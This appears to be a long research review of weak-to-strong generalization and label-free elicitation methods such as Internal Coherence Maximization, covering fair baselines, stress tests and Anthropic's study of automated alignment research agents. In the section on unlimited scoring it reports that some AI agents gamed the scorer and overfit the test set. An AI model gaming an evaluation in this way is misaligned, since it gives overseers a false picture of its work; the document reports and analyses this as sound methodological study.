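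## Label-free methods and the simple controls that rival them

Comparing a trained student with a prompted model doesn't separate the effect of the weak labels from that of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on labels it generated gives a closer comparison. This is one form of label-free elicitation (papers call it unsupervised elicitation), which draws out a model's existing knowledge without ground-truth or weak labels.

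### What a label-free student isolates

Suppose, as before, that the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 80% and a new weak-to-strong method 74%. The method beats a zero-shot prompt, which scores 65%. But if the strong model also reaches 74% after fine-tuning on its own labels for the same questions, the weak labels added no measurable benefit. Both students saw the same questions and learned the same format, and differed mainly in the source of their labels. If the self-labelled student had scored 68%, the method's 6-point lead would be reasonable evidence that the weak labels helped.

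This comparison matters most for methods that mix weak labels with the strong model's own answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* observes that some weak labels harm the student. Its method trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer, uses the model's own answers for those, and keeps weak labels for the rest. A control that used the model's own answers for every question would show what the remaining weak labels add.

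Label-free methods still depend on people to describe the task and, in many cases, to state which answers contradict each other. Anthropic acknowledges that its best-known label-free method needs human input, such as a task description.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization finds its labels

That method is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced. It searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another and that contain no contradictions. The score of a labelled set D is

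U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D), the mutual predictability, is the log-probability that the model gives to each example's label when all the other labelled examples are in the prompt, summed over all examples. I(D) is the number of contradictions between pairs of labels, and α, initially 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

For example, there might be four statements to label: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Consistency requires one true statement in each opposing pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours the one in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, because the model treats them as instances of the same concept. Without the consistency term, the search could score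 highly by labelling every statement "true", since a constant label is easy to predict.

Checking every possible labelling of a large dataset is infeasible, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to the set. The search can also revisit an example and correct its label.
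3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely when the rest of the labelled set is in the prompt.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines.
6. Use the finished labels as prompt examples, or fine-tune the model on them.

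Accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search escape a poor set of early labels. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at the start and about 37% after 57 steps.

### Results against correct and human labels

The main experiments used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer is true, for questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two assistant replies is more helpful and harmless. Each training set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The table shows accuracy (%) after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

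| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 1.0 | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 ± 0.7 | 81.9 ± 1.6 | 65.2 ± 0.5 |
| ICM | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 0.7 |

ICM came within about a point of ground truth on two tasks and beat human labels on the third, Alpaca. Those human labels came from one annotator per example, while the test labels were majority votes of four, so ICM beat a noisy form of human supervision. On another task, predicting which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM matched ground truth at about 80%, while human annotators scored 60%.

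Wen and colleagues tested whether any labels as accurate as ICM's would work equally well. They randomly corrupted correct labels until the two sets were equally accurate, then used each set in long prompts. ICM's labels worked substantially better, perhaps because even their errors fit how the model already represents the task.

They also designed a task that ICM could not solve. Of two poems, the one that mentioned the sun was always labelled "better", but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because agreement among the model's own judgements could not reveal this arbitrary preference.

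For a larger test, the researchers trained a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons without human labels, then used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The reward model did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. Good labels evidently still helped on two difficult parts of the evaluation, where most reward models were close to chance but the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

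### Controls built from ICM's parts

ICM combines several ideas, any of which might explain its results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, identified five: random examples in the prompt, reuse of the model's predictions as new examples, a preference for confident predictions, logical consistency, and mutual predictability. They built simple procedures from the first four and tested them on the same datasets and models as ICM, with similar settings.

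They measured what share of the gap each procedure closed between the untrained model and the same model with correct labels, so these percentages are not comparable with ordinary PGR.

| Control | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated relabelling with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

For the fine-tuning results, the control labelled 512 training examples, the model trained on them, and the updated model labelled the next batch. After three passes through the data, the researchers tested the model without any examples in its prompt.

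### What random labels can convey

The random-label control puts a few training examples before the test question, with half labelled "true" and half "false" at random. The labels carry no information about which answers are correct, but the prompt still shows that the answer should be "true" or "false", what kind of claim the model is judging, and that both answers are about equally common. If the model can already judge such claims, this may be enough for it to answer well.

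On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones. About 10 of the roughly 17 points gained there with correct labels therefore did not depend on the labels being correct.

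Some of the original zero-shot scores were also low because the prompts ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the following word, and after a separate space they predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for zero-shot prompting and more for random-label prompting. On the blog-post task, zero-shot accuracy rose from 65% in the original paper to about 75% in the follow-up, while accuracy with correct labels fell from 80% to 78%. This reduced the gap that a label-free method could close from 15 points to about 3.

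Random labels made the model significantly worse than zero-shot prompting on the blog-post task, so the 53–93% range evidently excludes that task.

### How repeated relabelling works

To go beyond random labels, Shrivastava and colleagues fed the model's own predictions back into its prompt, a procedure they call bootstrapping. (It does not involve the intermediate models used in weak-to-strong bootstrapping.)

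1. Label a random subset of the training questions with a zero-shot prompt.
2. Draw eight of these predictions, four "true" and four "false", and use them as prompt examples to label a new subset.
3. Draw a larger number of the new predictions and repeat.
4. Use the final labels as prompt examples for the test questions, or fine-tune on them.

If the first predictions are somewhat better than chance, they help the model identify the right concept, so its next predictions are more accurate and make better examples. Results on GSM8K improved little until the second round, while one round was enough to match the results from correct labels on the blog-post task. Further rounds added at most 1 or 2 points to prompting accuracy, and starting from random labels made little difference. Keeping only the most confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but most of the benefit disappeared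 with more rounds.

Consistency was the other useful ingredient. Suppose the model gives a correct solution an 80% chance of being right and an incorrect one 70%. Both count as "true" if they are judged separately, so accuracy is 50%. But if the two solutions give different answers, at most one can be right, so the control marks only the higher-scoring one "true" and gets both labels correct. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected this way worked almost as well as fine-tuning on ground-truth labels, without search or relabelling.

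On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule revealed information about the correct labels. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the original experiment grouped answers by their ground-truth labels. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that does not host its national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked false, so the rule requires them to have the same label. A model that recognises one as false can then label the other three correctly without knowing anything about those cities. Shrivastava and colleagues kept this rule to make their results comparable with the original, so neither study's consistency-based results on TruthfulQA are strictly label-free.

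### What remains of ICM's advantage

ICM kept a clear advantage over random labels alone on GSM8K and the blog-post task, where ICM matched correct labels and random labels did not. It has much less room to improve on relabelling with consistency, which closed between 91% and 99% of the gap after fine-tuning. ICM closed about 96% on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA, according to the original paper. The studies used different prompt formats, so differences this small are weak evidence of which method is better.

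Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's scores from the original paper because they could not reproduce them. When they ran the released code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. They confirmed the settings with the original researchers and heard of similar problems elsewhere. Reporting the peak accuracy would have meant using ground-truth labels to decide when to stop.

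ICM is supported by an experiment in production-scale training, which the follow-up did not attempt. But that experiment used a modified algorithm. It starts with the model's own labels, makes them consistent by using the most confident prediction in each group, and repeatedly retrains the model to relabel held-out parts of the data. It does not accept or reject individual labels according to U, and its structure is close to that of the simple control.

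It is also unclear why ICM outperforms contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older label-free method that trains a linear probe to give confident and opposite scores to a statement and its negation. In the ICM paper, CCS scored 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, 10 to 28 points below ICM. However, ICM could fine-tune the model, while CCS trained only a probe. When Shrivastava and colleagues applied mutual predictability to a probe, the probe performed about as well as CCS.

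All of these results also depend on a low ceiling. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled training examples as the original study used. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels, which sets the ceiling, gained roughly 10 points. The label-free controls gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. If the floor is 50%, the label-free student scores 77%, and the ceiling rises from 78% to 88%, the share of the gap closed falls from 96% to 71%. Small training sets mainly bring out abilities a model already has, while larger ones probably add new ones. ICM might also fall further behind the ceiling, but the researchers did not test it on the larger sets. A weak-to-strong study should therefore run its label-free baseline at the same data size as its method.

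*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why simple and complex methods agree. It treats ICM, repeated relabelling and debate between models as ways of optimising the same quantity, coherence, which is roughly the joint probability the model assigns to its answers. If so, agreement between these methods is not independent evidence that their labels are correct, and they may all fail when the most coherent set of answers is wrong.

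### When another feature is more prominent than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that label-free methods applied to a model's activations seemed to pick up the most prominent feature, whether or not it was knowledge. They also proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency conditions used by CCS, so a feature such as whether a sentence mentions a dog can divide statements as neatly as whether it is true.

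*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods under conditions likely to cause problems. The methods included zero-shot prompts, random-label prompts, repeated relabelling (an alternative to ICM that takes less compute), and CCS and other probes, one of which was trained on labelled examples of an easier task.

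In one GSM8K experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of them at random, so the feature gave no clue about which solution was correct.

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement with one solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
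| A different grammatical tense | Within 2 points |

These figures describe most methods, but not all. The ordering fits the explanation that features more prominent to the model do more damage. An ordinary GSM8K test would not have revealed this weakness.

Some datasets need no added feature because they already have labels for a second one. LIAR contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers agreed better with the leaning labels. When it asked whether the statements were factually correct, the answers also agreed better with the leaning labels for every method except ensembles of one type of probe. Results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from a news site. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the answers from every method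 except repeated relabelling matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

A small model may also not know whether a political statement is accurate, so a low LIAR score alone does not prove that a prominent feature displaced knowledge the model had. To help separate the two explanations, Canavan and colleagues included ceilings from models trained on correct labels.

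### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of correct and incorrect examples, but someone looking for malicious code may have almost only safe code to train on. Canavan and colleagues varied the balance of the training data and tested whether each method could tell the two classes apart.

On GSM8K, CCS and a related probe did about as well or better when every training solution was incorrect, but significantly worse when every solution was correct. The effect of class imbalance can therefore depend on which class is missing.

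Results were poorer on Ctrl-Z, a dataset of computer commands in which some sequences download and run malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on a labelled easier task exceeded an AUC of 0.75. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance could not affect it because it never used the unbalanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the same experiments, adds that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as answer length.

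Even these scores overstate how well some probes perform. CCS finds a direction that separates two groups but does not identify which group is "true", and the researchers chose whichever interpretation gave the higher AUC. A user without correct labels would have to guess.

The remaining experiment mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to political claims. The researchers measured this with relative confidence:

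relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

G is the set of mathematics scores, and X is an equal mixture of mathematics and politics scores. Suppose the mathematics scores are +4 or −4 in equal numbers. If the politics scores are +1 or −1, relative confidence is 8 / 8.5, or 94%. If the politics scores are also +4 or −4, relative confidence is 50%, which means the method's confidence is the same on both subjects.

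Some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. Some methods had mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics, while repeated relabelling ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Apparently, the feedback that improves a roughly correct concept can also turn a political tendency into a firm rule. The researchers concede that this mixture of mathematics and politics is unrealistic and that the sharp difference between the two parts caused some of the failures.

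No method performed reliably well across all three challenges. Combining probes or adding labelled examples of an easier task sometimes helped but did not solve the problem.

### Choosing datasets that can separate methods

When random labels, repeated relabelling and ICM all score close to the ceiling, the methods may be equally good, or the dataset may be too easy to separate them. On balanced questions where truth is the most prominent pattern, almost any method that directs the model's attention to the task will find it. Similar scores on such questions do not imply that the methods would perform similarly on other datasets. Researchers should also run the baselines on datasets where they expect those baselines to fail.

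Canavan and colleagues tested no weak-to-strong methods and no fine-tuning, so their stress tests do not show that weak labels would do better. Weak labels might help a great deal. Suppose a naive student and a label-free student both score 77% on ordinary GSM8K, but on LIAR the naive student scores 65% and the label-free student 55%. The supervisor's contribution would be visible only on LIAR, where its labels taught the student to track factual correctness. But a supervisor that confused political leaning with truth would pass that mistake on to the student. The confidence loss might make this worse by reinforcing predictions that already follow the wrong feature.

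A useful set of tests would include an ordinary benchmark, a task with a prominent misleading feature, and training data with few examples of one class. Questions without factual answers are worth adding if users will rely on the model's confidence. Tasks like the sun poems are less informative, because a sentence of instructions could replace the weak labels. The most informative tasks are those where the strong model scores highly after training on a few correct labels, which shows it has the relevant knowledge, but simple label-free methods fail to elicit that knowledge.

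Developers can also end up optimising for the stress tests themselves. In a discussion of the follow-up by Shrivastava and colleagues, one reader worried that developers would adopt the smallest fix that improved the latest benchmark. Someone replied that solving 90% of the problem would still be valuable if the result held across several realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, and did not exploit differences between the benchmarks and real use. For a weak-to-strong paper, this means holding out at least one difficult dataset during development and running both the new method and its label-free controls on it only at the end.

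## Equal information, computing and tuning effort

A baseline gives a fair comparison only if it has the same resources as the new method. Otherwise the new method may score higher because it had more correct labels, more training runs or more attempts to find good settings. The table lists common differences and a control for each one.

| Resource | Advantage a method may have | Control |
|---|---|---|
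| Information | Some correct labels | Let the baseline use the same labels |
| Information | Known proportion of "yes" answers | Set the baseline's decision threshold to match it |
| Information | Several weak supervisors | Train naive students on the same supervisors' averaged labels |
| Computing | Longer training | Give the baseline as many training steps, with early stopping on weak labels |
| Computing | Several students whose predictions it combines | Average an equal number of naive students |
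| Computing | Several predictions per test question | Let the baseline make as many |
| Tuning | More settings tried | Try as many settings for the baseline |
| Tuning | More looks at the test score | Score both final versions once on new data |

### Information

Access to correct labels is usually the most important thing to equalise. Suppose a method uses 200 correct labels to choose its settings and scores 74%, while a naive student that uses none scores 70%. To find out what the method adds, researchers can use the same 200 labels to choose the naive student's settings. They should also fine-tune the strong model directly on those labels, because if that model scores 76%, the weak labels were unnecessary.

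Class balance is easier to overlook because a method can assume it without using any labels, as the confidence loss does. Extra supervisors, such as RAVEN's three, also add information because each learned from correct labels.

The format of a task can also provide information. In a preference task, for instance, a model should pick the same reply whichever one comes first. Suppose a student gives reply A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first, but only a 30% chance when B comes first. The average is 45%, so averaging over both orders changes the student's answer from A to B when A comes first. If a method relies on this symmetry, its baseline should also average over both orders.

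### Computing

An ensemble can be more accurate than any of its members. If three students each get 70% of yes/no questions right, a majority vote gets about 78% right when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same errors. Naive students that learn from the same weak labels share many errors, so an ensemble of them will probably fall between these extremes, and researchers have to train it to find out where. A single naive student is still worth reporting, because it shows what the option that uses the least computing achieves.

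Some studies fix the computing budget in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

This made the methods comparable in computing but not in tuning effort. The agents tested roughly 150 methods for each problem and kept the best. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but could not revise it after seeing its score. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the agents' win as a direct comparison with people.

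### Tuning

Picking the best of 150 scores also overstates how good the winning method is, as picking the best of several prompts does. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result is biased upwards for this reason.

Tuning alone can produce large gains over published results. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four coding agents could improve on the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks. Each agent had eight GPUs for 12 hours. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published model, by between 1.1% and 64.4%. The agents mostly used familiar engineering, such as changing the learning rate, enlarging the model or training for longer, and rarely devised methods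 specific to the scientific problem.

These were not weak-to-strong tasks, and reporting the best of four agents inflates the results somewhat. But the results show that a published score can be improved a lot without a new idea. A new method may therefore beat an old score because of engineering that would also have improved the old method.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is a reasonable rule, but a method with six adjustable settings needs more trials than one with two and may end up less well tuned. This is arguably fair, because people using that method would face the same difficulty. To compare the methods at their best, researchers can instead tune each one until further trials stop helping, and report how many trials it needed.

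### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen and colleagues' study of automated weak-to-strong research, published in April 2026, reported a very large improvement over its baselines, but its methods and the baselines had very different resources. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the models was wide, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

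The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The training data came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined held-out examples from both with examples from two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to check whether students also performed well on unfamiliar data. The researchers reserved for later tests their mathematics and coding tasks, in which the model judges whether a solution is correct.

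Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- naive fine-tuning on all the weak labels
- fine-tuning on only the labels the supervisor was confident about
- label-free elicitation, starting from the strong model's zero-shot answers
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge

Their best PGR was 0.23. The optimised prompt in their zero-shot baseline came from Anthropic's work with its own pretrained models. Reusing that prompt avoids tuning one on the test set, but a prompt that suits Anthropic's models may not be the best for Qwen. The baselines did not include the confidence loss or a naive ensemble.

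Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. They shared findings and code, had access to the baseline implementations, and could request a test score as often as they liked. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

### What explains the rise from 0.23 to 0.97

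If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also build on the researchers' code, use methods that needed more computing, and check their test scores as often as they wanted. The study therefore shows that this automated search found much higher-scoring methods than a week of manual tuning did, but not how much of the 0.74 difference came from better methods rather than more search, because no comparable search was run on the existing methods.

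The missing control would have the same nine agents spend 800 hours tuning only the four existing methods, with the same access to test scores. If they reached 0.50, extra search would account for 0.27 of the difference, leaving 0.47 for the new methods. The final versions of both the existing and new methods would then need scoring on new data, because a flexible method can overfit a test set more than a simple one, even with equal access to it.

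A second team of nine agents, the same size as the first, had no assigned directions and quickly settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still reached almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. The gap of roughly 0.3 between the teams suggests that the variety of methods mattered as well as the number of attempts. With only one team in each condition, chance may explain some of the gap.

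Unlimited scoring makes all the agents' results on this task uncertain. Some agents gamed the scorer, and Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours of search. Even an agent that is not trying to cheat will overfit, because if it keeps every change that raises the test score, it will keep some that helped only by chance.

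### A curriculum and a 16-student ensemble

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of the simplest is a two-phase curriculum that scored 0.68. It trains the student for two epochs on the half of the examples the supervisor is most confident about, then for three epochs on all the examples at half the learning rate.

The method that scored 0.93 is the much more complex procedure mentioned earlier, which uses a CCS probe, resampled training data, gradient-free search and 16 students.

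The evolutionary search makes small random changes to each student's weights and tests each change and its opposite on 200 unlabelled training examples. It then moves the weights towards whichever makes the student's predictions more confident and more consistent between the two orders of the replies. For each test question, the method discards the highest and lowest 15% of the 16 students' predictions and combines the rest.

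| | Two-phase curriculum | Probe, evolutionary search and ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| PGR | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Final students | 1 | 16 |
| Predictions per test question | 1 | 32 (16 students, both orders) |
| Sources of information | Weak labels and the supervisor's confidence | The same, plus the strong model's activations and consistency between orders |

With a single student, the curriculum achieves 0.45 of the 0.70 improvement from 0.23 to 0.93, or almost two-thirds. This simple method still needs a control for its training schedule. Its two epochs on half the data and three on all of it are equivalent to four full epochs. Comparing it with a naive student trained for four epochs on examples in random order, with the same drop in learning rate, would show whether starting with confident labels made a difference.

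Comparing 0.68 with 0.93 cannot isolate the effect of the ensemble, because almost everything else differs too. Separating that effect from the others would take at least four more runs, marked "control" in this table.

| Training procedure | One student | 16 students |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | Control | Control |
| Two-phase curriculum | 0.68 | Control |
| Probe, resampling and evolutionary search | Control | 0.93 |

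All six versions should average over both orders of the replies, so the curriculum would also need rescoring. Suppose its single-student PGR stayed at 0.68 and an ensemble of 16 curriculum students reached 0.85. Ensembling would then account for 0.17 of the 0.25 difference between the two discovered methods, and the probe and evolutionary search would add only 0.08. But if one student from the complex procedure scored 0.90 on its own, the other 15 would add very little.

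Testing ensembles of only one kind of student could be misleading. Random search may make students differ more from one another, in which case averaging would help the complex method more than it helps the curriculum. Another run with 16 students but no evolutionary search would show whether the search is worthwhile.

Wen and colleagues also tracked complexity over the whole search, using the length of each method's code and pseudocode and a complexity rating by Claude. Complexity and PGR rose together at first, but later PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed. This counts against the worry that the agents succeeded only by adding more and more tricks, though the later gains could have come from better ideas, better settings, or a closer fit to the test set.

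The later study of deception and sycophancy found a similar pattern. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the blog version of that study, reports that complex methods tended to score higher, but mainly because methods became both more complex and more effective as the search went on. Among methods from the same stage of the search, the relationship weakened or reversed. This suggests that comparing an early simple method with a late complex one would exaggerate the benefit of complexity, since the late method also draws on more accumulated experience.

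### Transfer to mathematics, code and production

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods that agents had discovered on chat preferences to the mathematics and coding tasks. They allowed the settings to change but did not add or remove components. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, the latter still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

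This is the study's best evidence that the methods themselves contributed to the improvement, because the agents developed them on a different task. The evidence is incomplete, partly because the researchers retuned the settings for each task. Both tasks also contained shortcuts. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. A method that responds to any prominent pattern could have benefited from such a shortcut without drawing out the student's knowledge.

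The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the winning method lost its effect here, and Anthropic's summary also refers to the agents' most effective method. According to Wen and colleagues, however, the production trial used a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task, not 0.97.

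That method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct, partly from how strongly the base model prefers one reply to the other. In production, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels reliably. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B. There is no evidence yet that any of the agents' other methods would work at this scale, though a single inconclusive trial does not rule them out.

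### Held-out tasks and models

Repeated use of a test set can also undermine the ban on using ground truth. If researchers choose a student's loss function by comparing ground-truth scores, correct labels have influenced the method even if the student never trains on them.

Burns and colleagues limited this risk by keeping GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of development. They tuned settings only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets, so good results on the other models and datasets show that the methods did not depend on tuning for a particular model or dataset.

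Holding out tasks tests whether a method depends on one dataset's quirks, and holding out models tests whether it works only for models of a certain size. The second test is weaker if the held-out model gets its own settings, as the largest students did with the confidence loss. Any rule for choosing those settings needs to be fixed before anyone sees the held-out model's results.

Chen and colleagues separated the stages of development more explicitly. Their agents improved methods using three to five benchmarks for each problem. The researchers then chose among the leading methods using another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Because this choice relied on the benchmark, they treated it as validation data and ran a separate test, in which an AI auditor held open-ended conversations with the model. Methods that agents developed on only one benchmark did not generalise, which is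 a good reason to develop methods on several tasks as well as test them on new ones.

Zhong and colleagues gave their agents only training data and, where available, validation data. A separate agent scored the finished models on test data withheld until the end. A weak-to-strong study could do the same by letting researchers or agents compare methods on several development tasks with known answers, then run the chosen method and its baselines on tasks they had not used. On those final tasks, they would have to choose every setting using weak labels or rules fixed beforehand.

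### When full tuning is out of reach

Researchers doing exploratory work may reply that they cannot tune every baseline fully. Training large models is expensive, and requiring new ideas to first beat ten carefully tuned alternatives would discourage people from trying them. Burns and colleagues' paper was useful despite its incomplete tuning, partly because it presented the successful methods as proofs of concept.

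Linear probes can reduce the problem because they are much faster to run than full fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues first saw promising results for the confidence loss and bootstrapping in experiments with probes. Researchers could use probes to compare many settings for a method and its baselines, then fine-tune only the best few. They would still need to confirm the result with full fine-tuning, since the best settings may differ.

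Where unequal tuning remains, a paper should disclose:

- how many settings the researchers tried for the method and for each baseline
- whether they chose settings using weak labels, ground truth or values from earlier papers
- how often they saw test scores during development
- how many training runs, students and predictions per question each final result required

Disclosing unequal tuning is enough to support a claim that a method is promising. If a method scores 74% after 50 trials and a baseline scores 70% with default settings, readers can see that the method works and that the 4-point lead may shrink. Disclosure is not enough to support a claim that the method is better, because readers cannot tell what the baseline would have scored after 50 trials. To support that claim, researchers can run all the baselines with little compute, pick the strongest, and give it the same number of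 trials as the new method.

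## How often papers run the simple comparisons

A comparison with equal resources is fair only if the paper includes the right baselines. There appears to be no published survey of how often weak-to-strong papers include them. The closest is *A review of weak to strong generalization*, a reading list from a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for small research groups. However, its purpose is to judge how promising the research direction is.

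### A count of three papers

A count across three papers gives some idea of the pattern: *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*; *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, which introduced RAVEN; and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), which introduced ConG, a method for training chat models. Three papers chosen for convenience cannot give a rate for the field, but these describe their baselines in detail and cover quite different tasks: yes/no questions, classification under distribution shift, and open-ended chat.

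In the table, "not found" means only that no such result turned up. The researchers may have run the comparison without reporting it.

| Comparison | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early stopping on weak labels | Not found | Unclear | Not found |
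| Confidence loss | Yes | Yes for classification; not applicable to preference tasks | Yes |
| Zero-shot strong model | Not found | Not found for text classification; not applicable to images; part of the preference metric | Yes |
| Few-shot prompting with weak labels | Not found | Not found for text; not applicable to images | Not found |
| Label-free method | Not found | Not found | Not found |
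| Equal-sized ensemble | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable |
| Repeated training runs | Not found | Yes | Unclear |
| Error bars | Not found | Standard deviations for some results | ± values |

All three papers compare their method with naive fine-tuning and some form of the confidence loss. None reports few-shot prompting with weak labels or a label-free method, and only the ConG paper lists the untrained strong model among its main results. Wen and colleagues' study of automated research, by contrast, included a zero-shot prompt and a label-free method but not the confidence loss.

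Early stopping is the hardest item to check. The selective method and its baselines all train for two epochs. RAVEN selects the length of training by validation loss, from 30, 50, 80 or 100 epochs for images. This gives every method a coarse form of early stopping, but the paper does not specify whether the validation labels were weak or correct. EleutherAI's write-up specifies this in one sentence.

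### RAVEN's baselines

RAVEN has the most thorough comparison of the three. It compares its method with seven alternatives and tunes both the method and the baselines by grid search. One alternative, co-supervised learning, needed five or seven supervisors on the image tasks, so the paper also reports results for RAVEN with the same number.

They also explain why some baselines are missing from their preference tasks, in which the strong model learns to write better replies. The supervisor scores replies and the strong model writes them, so the confidence loss cannot directly combine their outputs.

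On three image tasks with distribution shift, average accuracy was 46.78% for naive fine-tuning with one supervisor, 49.76% for a plain ensemble of three, and 51.97% for RAVEN, which also uses three. Averaging the supervisors' predictions accounts for 2.98 points, or 57%, of RAVEN's 5.19-point gain over naive fine-tuning. Without the ensemble comparison, readers might have credited the whole gain to RAVEN's adaptive weighting. On the Amazon reviews, a plain ensemble did no better than naive fine-tuning, so researchers cannot assume in advance how much averaging will contribute.

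The paper also includes a comparison that would be invalid as a baseline. The researchers used ground truth to find the most accurate of the three supervisors, then trained the student on that supervisor alone. They present this as a hypothetical case, since nobody could identify the best supervisor without correct labels. The student scored 51.66%, slightly below RAVEN. The comparison is still informative because it shows that RAVEN did about as well as choosing the best supervisor would have.

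The main missing comparison is a prompted baseline for the text-classification tasks. One of these tasks uses medical exam questions, with the medical language models Meditron-7B and Meditron-70B as students. The 7-billion-parameter model's ceiling was only 27.6%, against 25.7% for its supervisor. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25%. Simply prompting the model with the questions might have beaten both scores.

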